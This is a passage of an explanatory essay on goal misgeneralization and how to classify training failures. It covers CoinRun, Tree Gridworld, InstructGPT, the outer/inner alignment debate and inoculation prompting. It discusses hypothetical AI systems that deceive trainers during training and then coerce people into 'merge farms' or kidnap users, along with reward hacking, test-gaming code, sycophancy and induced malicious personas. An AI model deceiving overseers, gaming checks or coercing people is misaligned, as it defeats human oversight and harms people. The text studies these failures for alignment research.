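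In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training but conflicting readings for some squares in the test. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified. Choosing an option that satisfies every candidate goal is sensible when the purpose is unclear, but an agent choosing between a yellow gem and a red line has no such option. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss benefits its designer didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. And the method can't find a purpose missing from the list of candidates.

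Rewards written for more environments give more evidence of what the designer wants. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and each reward counts as separate evidence. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes new environments to the designer and learns from the rewards she writes for them. For CoinRun, a useful proposal would be a level with the coin on a ledge. To write a reward for that level, the designer would have to decide whether she wants the coin or the exit, so she would be stating her goal rather than leaving it to be inferred.

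### Tree Gridworld

The DeepMind researchers' own examples differ in how much evidence supports the label "intended". In Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns 1 for each tree it chops, they name "chop trees sustainably" as the intended goal and "chop trees as fast as possible" as the misgeneralized one. The reward itself supports this choice. When $n$ of a maximum of ten trees are standing, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

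$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

A new tree appears about every four steps when six are standing, but only about every million steps when the board is empty. In the long run the agent can't chop more trees than grow, so an agent that keeps the board nearly empty earns far less reward than one that leaves several trees standing.

But "in the long run" is part of the designers' purpose, and a reward of 1 per tree doesn't include it. Over a short enough period, the fastest chopper earns the most reward, and a logger whose lease runs out next week might want that. The researchers specified the long run by describing the task as never-ending, with no resets.

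Once the agent had learned restraint, the boards usually held six to nine trees. Given this later success, the earlier phase can also be described as one in which the agent may have been pursuing long-run reward but had not yet learned how slowly an empty board recovers. Both descriptions fit its behavior at the time. We know from the designers' purpose that they didn't want the agent to clear the forest, but that doesn't help us choose between the descriptions.

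### Evaluating Expressions

This experiment used no reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for the value of each before giving the answer.

When the researchers tested Gopher on expressions with one or three unknowns, it generally asked for the values it needed. But when they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and it answered 8 after the user replied "6". According to Shah and colleagues, the model always asked at least one question before answering. The ten examples fit the rule "ask at least one question, then compute" as well as they fit "ask only for what you don't know".

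The evidence about the purpose is unusually good here. The prompt opens by describing a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and that asks for the values of any unknowns. The researchers wrote this before the test, and the word "zero" covers the case where the candidate goals differ. Convention and people's judgment support the same goal, since hardly anyone would ask what 6 is.

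The researchers describe the intended goal as computing the expression "with minimal user interaction", but the prompt doesn't mention minimizing interaction. This makes no difference for 6 + 2. It could matter for an expression like $x-x$, where the prompt requires the model to ask for the value of $x$, even though it could answer 0 without asking.

### InstructGPT

The evidence about the purpose of InstructGPT's designers is plentiful but mixed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted the model to avoid causing physical, psychological or social harm, but also to follow the user's intention. These aims conflict when a user wants advice on stealing from a grocery store.

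Their instructions to the labelers, the contractors who compared the model's answers, don't resolve the conflict. The priority on helpfulness applied only during training. In the final evaluations, the labelers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and the instructions changed in the course of the project. Depending on which instructions express what the researchers wanted, and on what the labelers would actually have preferred, the advice on stealing gets one of four verdicts:

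| The designers wanted | The labelers would have preferred | Verdict on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | A refusal | Goal misgeneralization |
| A refusal | The advice | Misspecified reward |
| The advice | The advice | No failure |
| The advice | A refusal | Both faults, which cancel out |

The stated aim of harmlessness makes the last two rows unlikely. So the designers' purpose is good evidence that something went wrong, but it can't show whether the cause was goal misgeneralization or a misspecified reward.

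The reward itself may not settle the question. It came from a second model, the *reward model*, which had learned from the comparisons to predict which answers the labelers would prefer. Someone with access to the reward model could use it to score the advice about stealing. But if the labelers compared few answers to harmful questions, as the DeepMind researchers suspect, that score would be an extrapolation from little relevant data. The reward model could then have the same kind of fault as the behavior it is supposed to judge.

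It is also unclear whose purpose counts. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. No one had asked shopkeepers, who would have had a firm view about the advice.

### Swapping the labels

One can see how much of a paper depends on its choice of intended goal by swapping the words "intended" and "proxy" throughout and checking which findings are still true.

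| Finding | After the swap |
|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs past coins that lie halfway through the level | Still true |
| Agents that trained with some coins elsewhere collect more of them in testing | Still true |
| Placing some coins elsewhere in training solves the problem | False, because it causes the problem |
| Gopher asks a question before adding 6 and 2 | Still true |
| The question is redundant | False, because the task calls for it |

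Swapping which goal is labeled as intended would not change findings about which feature an agent follows or what changes its behavior, but words such as "failure", "robust" and "solves" would no longer apply. Papers about remedies therefore depend more on the label than papers that only demonstrate a behavior. For example, the conclusion by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that regret-based training makes agents more robust would no longer hold.

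The swap has an exception, because an agent that pursues neither goal well can fail whichever one was intended. For Monster Gridworld, the game with apples and shields, the DeepMind researchers describe a range of goals, from preferring shields only while monsters are around, which they intended, to always preferring shields. The agent ended up somewhere in between. If they had intended it to always prefer shields, it would still have fallen short, because it spent time on apples.

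A word that doesn't survive the swap can still be right, but it needs support from outside the agent's behavior. The next step is to ask what evidence the swapped version would contradict. It would contradict the prompt in Evaluating Expressions and the long-run reward in Tree Gridworld. For InstructGPT, it would contradict the aim of harmlessness but fit the instructions for training. For the yellow gem and the red line, it would contradict no evidence, so calling one of them intended is a stipulation.

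### Purposes named after the result

An obvious objection to using the designer's purpose is that anyone can name a purpose after seeing the result. An experimenter could say that she wanted lines if the agent takes the yellow gem, and that she wanted yellow things if it takes the red line. She would report a failure either way, so we learn nothing about the agent from her report.

The objection is right about experimenters who choose this way, and declaring the intended goal in writing before the test prevents this. But an experimenter who knows that similar networks usually follow color can still declare that shape is intended, and then wait for the failure she expects. The verdict on her agent would be fair, but a count of such verdicts wouldn't show how often agents go wrong. The DeepMind researchers admit that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so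 the examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, which is reasonable for a benchmark but guarantees a high failure rate.

The objection goes too far, however, if it rejects every purpose that someone first states after the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family. He complained only afterwards, but nobody doubts that he already wanted edible food when he made the wish, because he had been eating all his life and would have been content if his food had stayed edible.

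A purpose that a designer names after a test is credible if there is evidence for it from before the test, such as design notes, a product description or instructions to labelers. It should also be possible to say which result would have counted as a success, and the designer should have been willing to accept that result.

Some designers can't meet this standard, because they never thought about a coin on a ledge and wrote nothing that bears on it. If someone asks one of them after the test what she wanted, she may form a preference on the spot and sincerely report it as one she already had. She can decide that her next agent should take the coin, but she has no good grounds for saying that this agent missed the goal she intended, because she had not yet intended anything for levels like these.

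## Deciding whose failure it is

Designers may have good evidence that an agent missed their intended goal, yet still disagree about whether to blame the agent, the reward, the training levels or themselves. One reason is that "whose failure is it?" combines three questions: what caused the behavior, what would have prevented it, and who is answerable for it.

What caused a failure, what would have prevented it, and who is responsible for it can be separate questions with different answers. Suppose a delivery van skids on an icy road. The ice caused the skid, winter tires would have prevented it, and the firm that decided not to buy them may have to pay for the damage. In CoinRun, the agent ran past coins because every training coin lay at the end of its level and because this training method tends to produce an agent that runs there. Moving a small share of the training coins would have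 largely prevented this. But nobody is to blame, because Langosco and colleagues arranged the failure in order to study it.

### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher and coauthor of *Goal Misgeneralization*, wrote a quiz about two imaginary AI systems. A company trains the first to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers merge the requests they judge useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. The programmers judge every request correctly during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements.

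The second scenario only adds detail. The system noticed that it was in training and wrote useful requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked ten or more full-time alignment researchers whether each scenario was a case of outer misalignment, inner misalignment or not clearly either. *Outer misalignment* means that the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. *Inner misalignment* is a fault in what the system learns, so that it doesn't pursue that objective. Most called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment.

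Shah argued that this can't be right, because every case of the second scenario is also a case of the first. Anyone who is sure that the second is inner should call the first either inner or ambiguous. The answers could be defended if deception explained only, say, 5% of the cases fitting the first description, since the first scenario would then probably be outer. A reader of the quiz said he had reasoned roughly this way, but Shah doubts that most of the researchers did, because he expects them to find deception fairly likely once they hear about the farms.

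He guesses that people answer "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the system's thinking. Most failures involve both, so people can't sort them this way. The researchers changed their minds quickly when they discussed the quiz, which suggests they had no settled method for answering it.

### Comparing objectives

One method applies the definitions of outer and inner misalignment by comparing what the designers wanted, the objective they wrote down and how the system behaves. By this method, CoinRun is an inner failure, because the code rewards collecting a coin wherever it is, but the agent runs past it.

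It is unclear what the written objective was for the pull-request system. The failure is inner if the objective was how well a request implements a feature, in a programmer's judgment, because the farms do badly by that measure. The failure is outer if the objective was the chance that a person clicks "merge", because the farms do very well by that. Both objectives gave the same reward for every request in training, so we can't tell from the training record which one it was.

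The verdict therefore depends on what reward the system would have received for a forced merge. One reader objected that people can often find this out by running the reward code or asking whoever gave the feedback. That works for CoinRun, but the question about the farms can be asked in two ways, with clear answers that lead to opposite verdicts. If the designers had described the farms to the programmers in advance, the programmers would surely have refused to give any reward. If the designers had simply left the merge button connected to the reward, each captive's click would have produced another reward.

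The same difficulty arises with InstructGPT's advice on stealing, because how we classify the failure depends on what the labelers would have preferred. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the DeepMind researchers expect such questions to get harder as systems become more complicated, because it will be harder both to summarize the rewards people gave and to work out the rewards they would have given.

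In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo starts from the same test as Langosco and colleagues, which classes a failure as outer if the agent gets high reward in the new environment and inner if it gets low reward. But he applies the test only to undesirable behavior, so for the designer who wanted an agent that finds exits, the agent would be aligned despite its low reward. Ngo accepts that the test works best when the new environment is similar to the old one, such as when an agent that learned Go by playing a program then plays a person.

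### Checking the feedback

Designers can classify a failure by looking only at the feedback the system received, which avoids having to decide what reward it would have received in new environments. The failure is outer if some of that feedback was incorrect, and inner if the feedback was correct but the system still behaved badly later.

This method needs a definition of good feedback. Suppose feedback is good if it rewards good output and doesn't reward bad output. Under that definition, both scenarios are inner alignment failures, because the programmers never merged a useless request in training. One reader of the quiz defended this answer by arguing that nobody can point to a moment in training when the system got a reward for doing something its programmers didn't want.

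If good feedback must also depend on the system's reasons, the second scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers gave bad feedback when they rewarded requests that the system wrote to deceive them. Almost all the researchers said the opposite. The first scenario is ambiguous, because the story doesn't include the system's reasons. Even CoinRun could be an outer failure by this standard, since the code gave a reward of 10 to an agent that may have touched the coin only on its way to the wall.

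Checking whether the feedback was good helps designers find a remedy more reliably than comparing their wishes with the written objective. If the feedback was bad, they can correct it, and if it was good, they can train the system in more varied situations. A gap between their wishes and the written objective may involve only rewards that training never uses, and correcting those leaves the system unchanged.

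But real training usually contains some bad feedback. If the programmers had wrongly merged three requests out of 100,000, few people would blame those three for the farms, and there is no exact number of wrong merges at which they should. The method also still requires judging some hypotheticals, such as whether the programmers would have approved a request that left out a feature to avoid a security problem.

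### Looking for the root cause

Ngo refines the distinction by asking what mainly caused the misbehavior. The failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect training rewards and inner if it was the system's inductive biases. Because rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, he suggests measuring how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehavior. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

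By this measure, the failure in basic CoinRun is clearly an inner one. A coin-seeker and an end-seeker do the same thing on every training level, so no choice of rewards on those levels could reward one more than the other.

The answer is less clear when 2% of the training coins are away from the end. None of the rewards is incorrect, which suggests that any remaining failure is inner. But the designers could give a reward of 100 instead of 10 for each of those coins. In the earlier example, where an end-seeker misses 60% of them, the average reward lost by ignoring them would rise from 0.12 to 1.2. If that were enough to produce a coin-seeker, changing 2% of the rewards would have prevented the failure, which suggests that it is outer. Ngo's two ways of describing an outer failure therefore give different answers here.

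Ngo's measure also depends on what designers can reward. Rewards are now mostly based on what a system does. If researchers learn to base them on activity inside the network, they could penalize deception directly, and more failures would count as outer failures. Ngo welcomes this because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

For systems that keep learning after deployment, he considers how easily their goals change. If a few corrections would have changed the system's goal in time, the people who chose its rewards during deployment were primarily responsible for the bad outcome. If the goal would have survived many corrections, the cause lies earlier, perhaps in the original rewards or in a strong inductive bias. Even excellent feedback can come too late if a system needs only a few steps to disable human control.

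The main weakness of Ngo's division is that it leaves out the training levels. Moving the coins largely fixed CoinRun, but this changes the levels and not the rule for reward. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post from 2023, therefore considers the reward function, the training environment and the learning algorithm separately. In one of its examples, a game of hide-and-seek, the hiders used a glitch to throw out a ramp that the seekers needed. People usually blame the reward, because the hiders earned it by exploiting the glitch, but the game's faulty physics also contributed.

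For CoinRun, the post suggests rewarding the agent more for reaching the coin quickly. That would not distinguish the two goals, because both lead to the coin equally fast. The post also suggests making the coin's pixels more prominent to the agent, which might work by changing the inductive bias, but it doesn't report a test.

There may also be no single root cause. The basic CoinRun failure required both a fixed coin and a training method that favors running to the end. Chance can contribute too. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained preferred different objects partly because of the random seed, but nobody could say that the experimenters chose the wrong seed.

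### Dividing the duties

Another alignment researcher, Chris Leong, traces the confusion to systems with narrow tasks. He imagines a question-answering system that gets a reward for each correct answer and kidnaps people to make them ask easy questions. One might blame the reward for including no penalty for kidnapping, or blame the training process, since the reward seems right for a system that only has to answer questions. Leong recommends that designers decide what the reward function should handle and what the training process should handle.

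An agreement about duties is better suited to deciding who is answerable for a failure than what caused it. If one team writes the rewards and another chooses the training situations, their agreement determines whose job it was to prevent kidnapping. But they have to make the agreement before the failure, because if they divide the duties afterwards, they can assign the failure to whichever team they like.

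Leong also says a reward function with a penalty for kidnapping would have stopped the system. That isn't always true, because a penalty that never applies during training can't change the policy. The penalty would have an effect if the training included simulated kidnappings, or if the system could read the reward rule and planned to follow it. A team could therefore fulfill its duty to write the right penalty and still not prevent a kidnapping.

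### Counting the training levels as part of the objective

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that many apparent inner failures are really outer ones. He reasons that when a system behaves badly after deployment, either its training objective favored that behavior or training failed to find the best policy for that objective. He counts the training data as part of the objective. He always attributes problems caused by distribution shift to the objective or the training procedure, even if the system has learned a goal of its own.

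Much of the disagreement depends on which levels to average over. Suppose a reward function $R$ is outer aligned on a collection of levels $D$ if every policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\big[V^R(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

does what the designers want. As before, $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's average total reward on level $\theta$. If $D$ contains only the original CoinRun training levels, running to the end maximizes this average, so CoinRun is an outer failure. If $D$ also includes levels with coins on ledges, only policies that take those coins maximize it. The reward function then passes, and the failure is inner. Wentworth averaged over the training data. Evan Hubinger, whose definition Wentworth was using, replied that he had meant all the data the environment could produce.

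Wentworth's verdict changes if 2% of the coins are moved. In the earlier example, an end-seeker then averages 9.88 on the training levels and a coin-seeker averages 10, so running to the end no longer maximizes the reward. If training still produced an end-seeker, the cause would be imperfect optimization. So two agents could behave identically in the test even though only one was trained on a faulty objective.

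A critic objected that training can never include every situation a system will meet, so nearly every problem after deployment would count as outer. Wentworth answered that the training and deployment environments don't have to be identical, because designers can choose methods that cope with the relevant changes. He was also willing to separate the choice of reward from *robustness*, which is whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment.

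An argument about whose failure it is needs to judge the reward and the robot on the same maps. Another participant returned to the robot that had never encountered lava in training. Suppose its designer gives it a reward of 100 for driving into lava. On maps without lava, that reward leads to good driving, so the reward passes. On maps with lava, the robot drives in and earns the 100, so the robot passes too. Someone who judges the reward on the training maps and the robot on the test maps will find no fault in either.

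DeepMind (2020) also used "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. By this definition, a designer who puts every coin at the end of the level has specified the task badly, even though every reward is correct. This fairly describes an exact tie between goals, since designers choose the training levels and better optimization cannot break the tie. But the same label would then cover both misspecified and underspecified rewards, which need different repairs.

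### Using the terms for plans

Shah concludes that researchers shouldn't try to classify every failure as outer or inner. He thinks a few cases are clear, including CoinRun and the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent earned points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. But he finds the two terms more useful for organizing a plan to build a safe system.

In his example of such a plan, designers first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that provides it. Finally, they look for new situations where the system would act badly, and fix those problems by adding the situations to training or changing the system's inductive bias. Providing good feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and finding the new situations to inner alignment. If good feedback must account for the system's reasons, checking for deception becomes part of providing feedback,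 though researchers traditionally treat deception as an inner alignment problem.

This conclusion is convincing for the pull-request system. Designers who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about the label, and settling the label wouldn't show them what to do. Designers can also prevent harm without removing its cause, for example by limiting what a system can do in case it has learned a bad goal.

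The terms are less helpful for deciding who is responsible. The programmers did their job in both scenarios, so if the feedback was at fault, the blame belongs to the people who decided to reward output alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that a system that does what its designers want and one that deceives them can behave identically throughout training. Designers who know this can't use the fact that the pull requests looked good as an excuse.

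### What the agent could have known

Shah also recommends asking what information the system has that its overseers don't. This question also helps in judging an agent, because it is hard to blame an agent for missing a goal it had no evidence of. In basic CoinRun, the agent had no such evidence, because the training reward fit both goals equally well.

*Cultural Transmission*, the experiment with the colored spheres, is different, because the agent could observe that it was losing reward. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. It has to visit the spheres in a repeating order that changes from one episode to the next. The rules for reward are:

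- The first sphere in an episode earns 1.
- Each later sphere earns 1 if it is the correct next one.
- A wrong sphere costs 1, and the agent has to continue the order from there.
- Going back into the sphere it has just left earns 0.

With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ possible orders. Two of them earn reward, because the agent may follow the correct order in either direction. With five spheres, a random guess is right with probability $2/24 = 1/12$. During training, a partner that knows the order visits the spheres in the correct order and disappears at some point in the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and then repeat the route from memory.

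*Goal Misgeneralization* tested this agent with five spheres and either a correct partner or an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The partner was present for the whole episode, and the tests used 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. With a correct partner, the agent scored about as well as the partner. With the anti-expert, it did far worse than an agent moving at random because of how reward is assigned. Following a correct partner through 20 spheres would earn 20, while following the anti-expert through 20 would earn 1 for the first and lose 1 for each of the other 19, for a total of −18.

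The original team had already observed similar behavior. When a partner showed the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, the agent kept following it. The agent also repeated a wrong route by itself after the partner that had shown it disappeared.

The agent could observe these penalties, as Shah and colleagues emphasize, and the penalties made the two goals distinguishable during the test. We would expect a person who understood the game to stop following after a few penalties, so it may seem that the agent knew better, or at least should have.

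But a number in an agent's input is useful only if the agent has learned how to use it. The team found the result unsurprising, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect partners. No partner in training led it to the wrong sphere, so training never rewarded it for abandoning a partner. When the agent was penalized in training, it had probably strayed from its partner's route, and the right response would have been to follow more closely.

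The agent also couldn't learn in the usual way during the test, because its network weights were fixed. The penalties could affect its behavior only through its memory of the current episode, so "it received negative reward and didn't learn" is misleading. Reward changes the policy in training, but in the test it was just another observation, like the color of a sphere.

The agent also may not have been able to pursue the intended goal. Without a partner, it had to find the correct order by trial and error, and the team reports that it could not solve the task when the partner was absent for the whole episode. DeepMind's definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists the agent's capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, but not working out an order by trial and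 error. A little extra training might have taught it this, which would satisfy the definition. Otherwise, the failure was partly a lack of skill.

The experiment shows that an agent can be given the information that separates two goals and still not use it. It doesn't show that the agent understood its mistake, or that it deserves blame as a person might. The team suggested training with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives, so that penalties would help the agent decide whom to follow. That remedy is the designers' responsibility, although *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that they hadn't set out to produce the failure.

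The deceptive pull-request system, by contrast, can trick its programmers only if it knows, in some sense, what they want, so teaching it more about the intended goal wouldn't help. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests exploiting the system's knowledge instead, by examining the network's internal workings or using other models to expose flaws in its work. If those methods revealed the deception, training could penalize it.

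The table gives each method's verdict on four cases. For CoinRun with 2% of the coins moved, the verdicts concern the coins the agent still misses.

| Method | Basic CoinRun | CoinRun with 2% of coins moved | Cultural Transmission | Pull-request system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing objectives | Inner | Inner | Inner | Inner if a forced merge earns nothing, outer if it earns reward |
| Checking feedback on output | Inner | Inner | Inner | Inner |
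| Checking feedback on reasons as well | Outer if the agent was already heading for the end | Outer if the agent was already heading for the end | Outer if the agent was already following regardless of reward | Outer if it was deceiving its trainers, otherwise unclear |
| Root cause (Ngo) | Inner | Unclear, since no reward was wrong but larger ones might have helped | Inner | Inner, unless rewards can depend on its internal workings |
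| Agreed duties (Leong) | Training process, if the reward only had to score coins | Training process, if the reward only had to score coins | Training process, if the reward only had to score spheres | Depends on whose duty it was to prevent coercion |
| Objective including training data (Wentworth) | Outer | Imperfect optimization | Outer | Outer |
| Evidence the agent had of the intended goal | None in training | About 2,000 training levels | Penalties during the test, which training had not taught it to use | Unknown in the first scenario; in the second, it knew what its trainers wanted |

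## Telling the learner what is intended

The CoinRun agent had no evidence in training that its designers wanted the coin, but designers can give a learner such evidence. Two groups tried this with agents that play games, and others have tried it with language models, which can read a description of what someone wants.

### One bit from a person

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, claim to have solved the CoinRun problem with an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained it in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then explored 50 new levels where the coin was in a random place and the game gave no reward. It moved mostly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps.

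The algorithm compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One gave a high score for being at the right of the level, and the other for getting the coin. The paper doesn't explain how the algorithm, which is proprietary, finds its hypotheses. A person then looked at two images, each scoring highly under a different hypothesis, and picked the one that deserved the reward. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with scattered coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version got no answer from a person and pursued the average of the two hypotheses instead.

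| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard CoinRun agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after the person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper says that ACE "uses no new reward information in the new environment". That is true if reward information means numbers from the game, but the person's answer indicates which goal is intended, which those numbers left open. If people pick the wrong image 1% of the time, one answer in favor of the coin multiplies a Bayesian learner's odds on "the coin" by 99, whereas all 100,000 training levels left those odds unchanged.

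The designer who wanted an agent that finds exits would have picked the other image, and ACE would have trained her agent to run to the end. So a person has to choose between the hypotheses that ACE finds. Armstrong and colleagues expect later versions to choose the right one without help. Those versions would need some other basis for choosing, such as knowledge of what people usually want from games, because the old rewards and the new images fit both hypotheses.

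The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the person's choice, because only the ACE agent had extra training, on levels with scattered coins. A better control would be an agent with the same extra training but with the "go right" hypothesis as its reward. Still, extra practice at dodging monsters wouldn't explain why, in one level, the ACE agent jumped past the coin and then went back for it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

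### GPT-4 as the judge

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used feedback from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, instead of a person. Their agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. As in the earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was somewhere in a region in the top right corner, and the size of the region varied from run to run.

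The mouse trained on the game's own reward for 50 million of its 75 million time steps. The researchers then gave 300 recordings of its behavior to GPT-4 and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse could not distinguish the cheese from its location. Following GPT-4's suggestion, they put the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 runs, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders because GPT-4 tended to choose whichever run came second. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, and in the main version it replaced the game's reward for the last 25 million steps.

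The researchers stated the intended goal in GPT-4's prompt ("Remember, the goal is that the mouse gets to the cheese"), so GPT-4 didn't have to work it out. Its role was to judge more runs against that goal than a person would want to. It was only moderately accurate, classifying 77% of paths correctly in a set where half led to the cheese. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself.

The feedback improved the mouse's test reward for regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, most of all for size 4. It made no difference for size 1. The mouse did the last part of its training in its original mazes, and at size 1 the cheese in those mazes was always in the corner. The reward model could penalize the mouse for going to the corner only when the cheese was elsewhere, so the mouse learned nothing about the intended goal from GPT-4's feedback.

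ACE avoided this problem by training on levels with scattered coins. Nait El Barj and Sautory mention a similar option for their maze, continuing training in the more varied mazes that GPT-4 suggested. They ruled it out because they wanted a method for cases where designers can't change the training environment or don't know the reward in new ones. In such cases, if the goals are exactly tied, even a perfect judge can't help a learner that can't read.

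### The same answers with different instructions

Developers can give a language model written information about a goal during training. The clearest experiments use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which an existing model learns to reproduce example answers. These examples replace the training reward and, like a reward, can be consistent with several goals.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on short math questions with answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Every answer had both traits, so the examples fit "speak Spanish", "use capitals" and "do both" equally well. In some runs, the researchers added one sentence of instruction before every training example. They tested each model on unrelated prompts without that sentence.

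| Instruction during training | Typical answers in the test |
|---|---|
| None | Spanish, in capitals |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English, often in capitals |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish, with almost no capitals |

A designer who wants a model to use capitals but not Spanish tells it to speak Spanish during training, and then removes the instruction. Contrary to what most people would expect, the instruction makes the model less likely to speak Spanish afterward, which is why the method is called inoculation prompting.

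Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting* paper, applied the method to an ambiguity that designers are more likely to meet in practice. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a greatest common divisor problem. The user was always right, and the example answers praised the user and confirmed the solution, so the examples fit both "agree with users who are right" and "agree with users". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often agreed with users who were wrong.

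Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this false agreement. With the original training prompts, warning the model during the test that the user might be wrong helped only a little, even with the best of seven warnings. So the same kind of information can matter much more during training than afterwards.

Both papers used control instructions to check whether the content of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Telling the model that its code often has a subtle error largely prevented this, whereas telling it in nearly the same words that users often ask for code did not. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" did little to reduce false agreement.

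### Why an instruction can break the tie

Adding an instruction to speak Spanish to every training example introduces another candidate goal, "speak Spanish when told to". The examples fit this goal exactly as well as "always speak Spanish", so they don't favor either one. Earlier training does favor the new goal in many language models, because they already tend to follow instructions and so need to change less to learn it.

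Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the model gives probability $p$ to answering in Spanish, and $z$ is the internal score that determines this probability. Fine-tuning lowers the loss $-\log p$, and its pressure on the score is

$$-\frac{d}{dz}(-\log p)=1-p$$

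If a model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, the pressure is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the pressure falls to 0.05. The instruction doesn't cover capitals, so the pressure to use them stays about as high as before.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this account. They first taught a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with either "You are Bob." or "You are Alice." as the instruction. The sentence about Bob suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. It doesn't mention a language, so it could work only because of what the model had already learned about Bob. The sentence about Alice had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

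This account doesn't explain every result. Wichers and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on coding solutions that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. Asking for such solutions during training made the model write correct code more often afterwards. But before fine-tuning, the same requests had not led it to write any such solutions, so they can't have made the cheating less surprising at the start. Perhaps the model learned to associate cheating with the request during fine-tuning.

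### Whether the model understands the statement

If a model learns such an association, the unwanted behavior should return whenever the prompt resembles the one used in training. In an extreme example, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on data that could lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. Training included an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. The resulting models identified as Hitler 90% of the time when given that instruction and never did so without a prompt.

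Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue more generally that removing an instruction before the test is itself a distribution shift, so a trait may disappear partly because the test no longer looks like training. The placebo in the experiment on insecure code partly guards against this, since removing the placebo also changed the prompt but didn't suppress the malicious answers. But experimenters should test with the training instruction as well as without it before they conclude that a model hasn't learned a trait.

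*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested whether the model responds to what the instruction means or only to its presence, using an invented word that appeared in the instructions during training. When the researchers negated the instruction, the model often misbehaved anyway, though how much it misbehaved varied widely between training runs. For a model that understood the instruction, the negation would have been a reason to behave normally.

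Other results suggest that meaning has some influence. In *Conditional misalignment*, slight rewordings that preserved the instruction's meaning also brought back the Hitler persona, while deleting the words "well-known" or "20th-century" did not. But Wichers and colleagues found that changing the first word of their instruction about the user's solution from "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective, though few readers would see much difference between the two. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), how closely a prompt reproduces the model's internal state from training is the best predictor of whether it revives a suppressed behavior, better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviors in one family of models.

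### Documents instead of instructions

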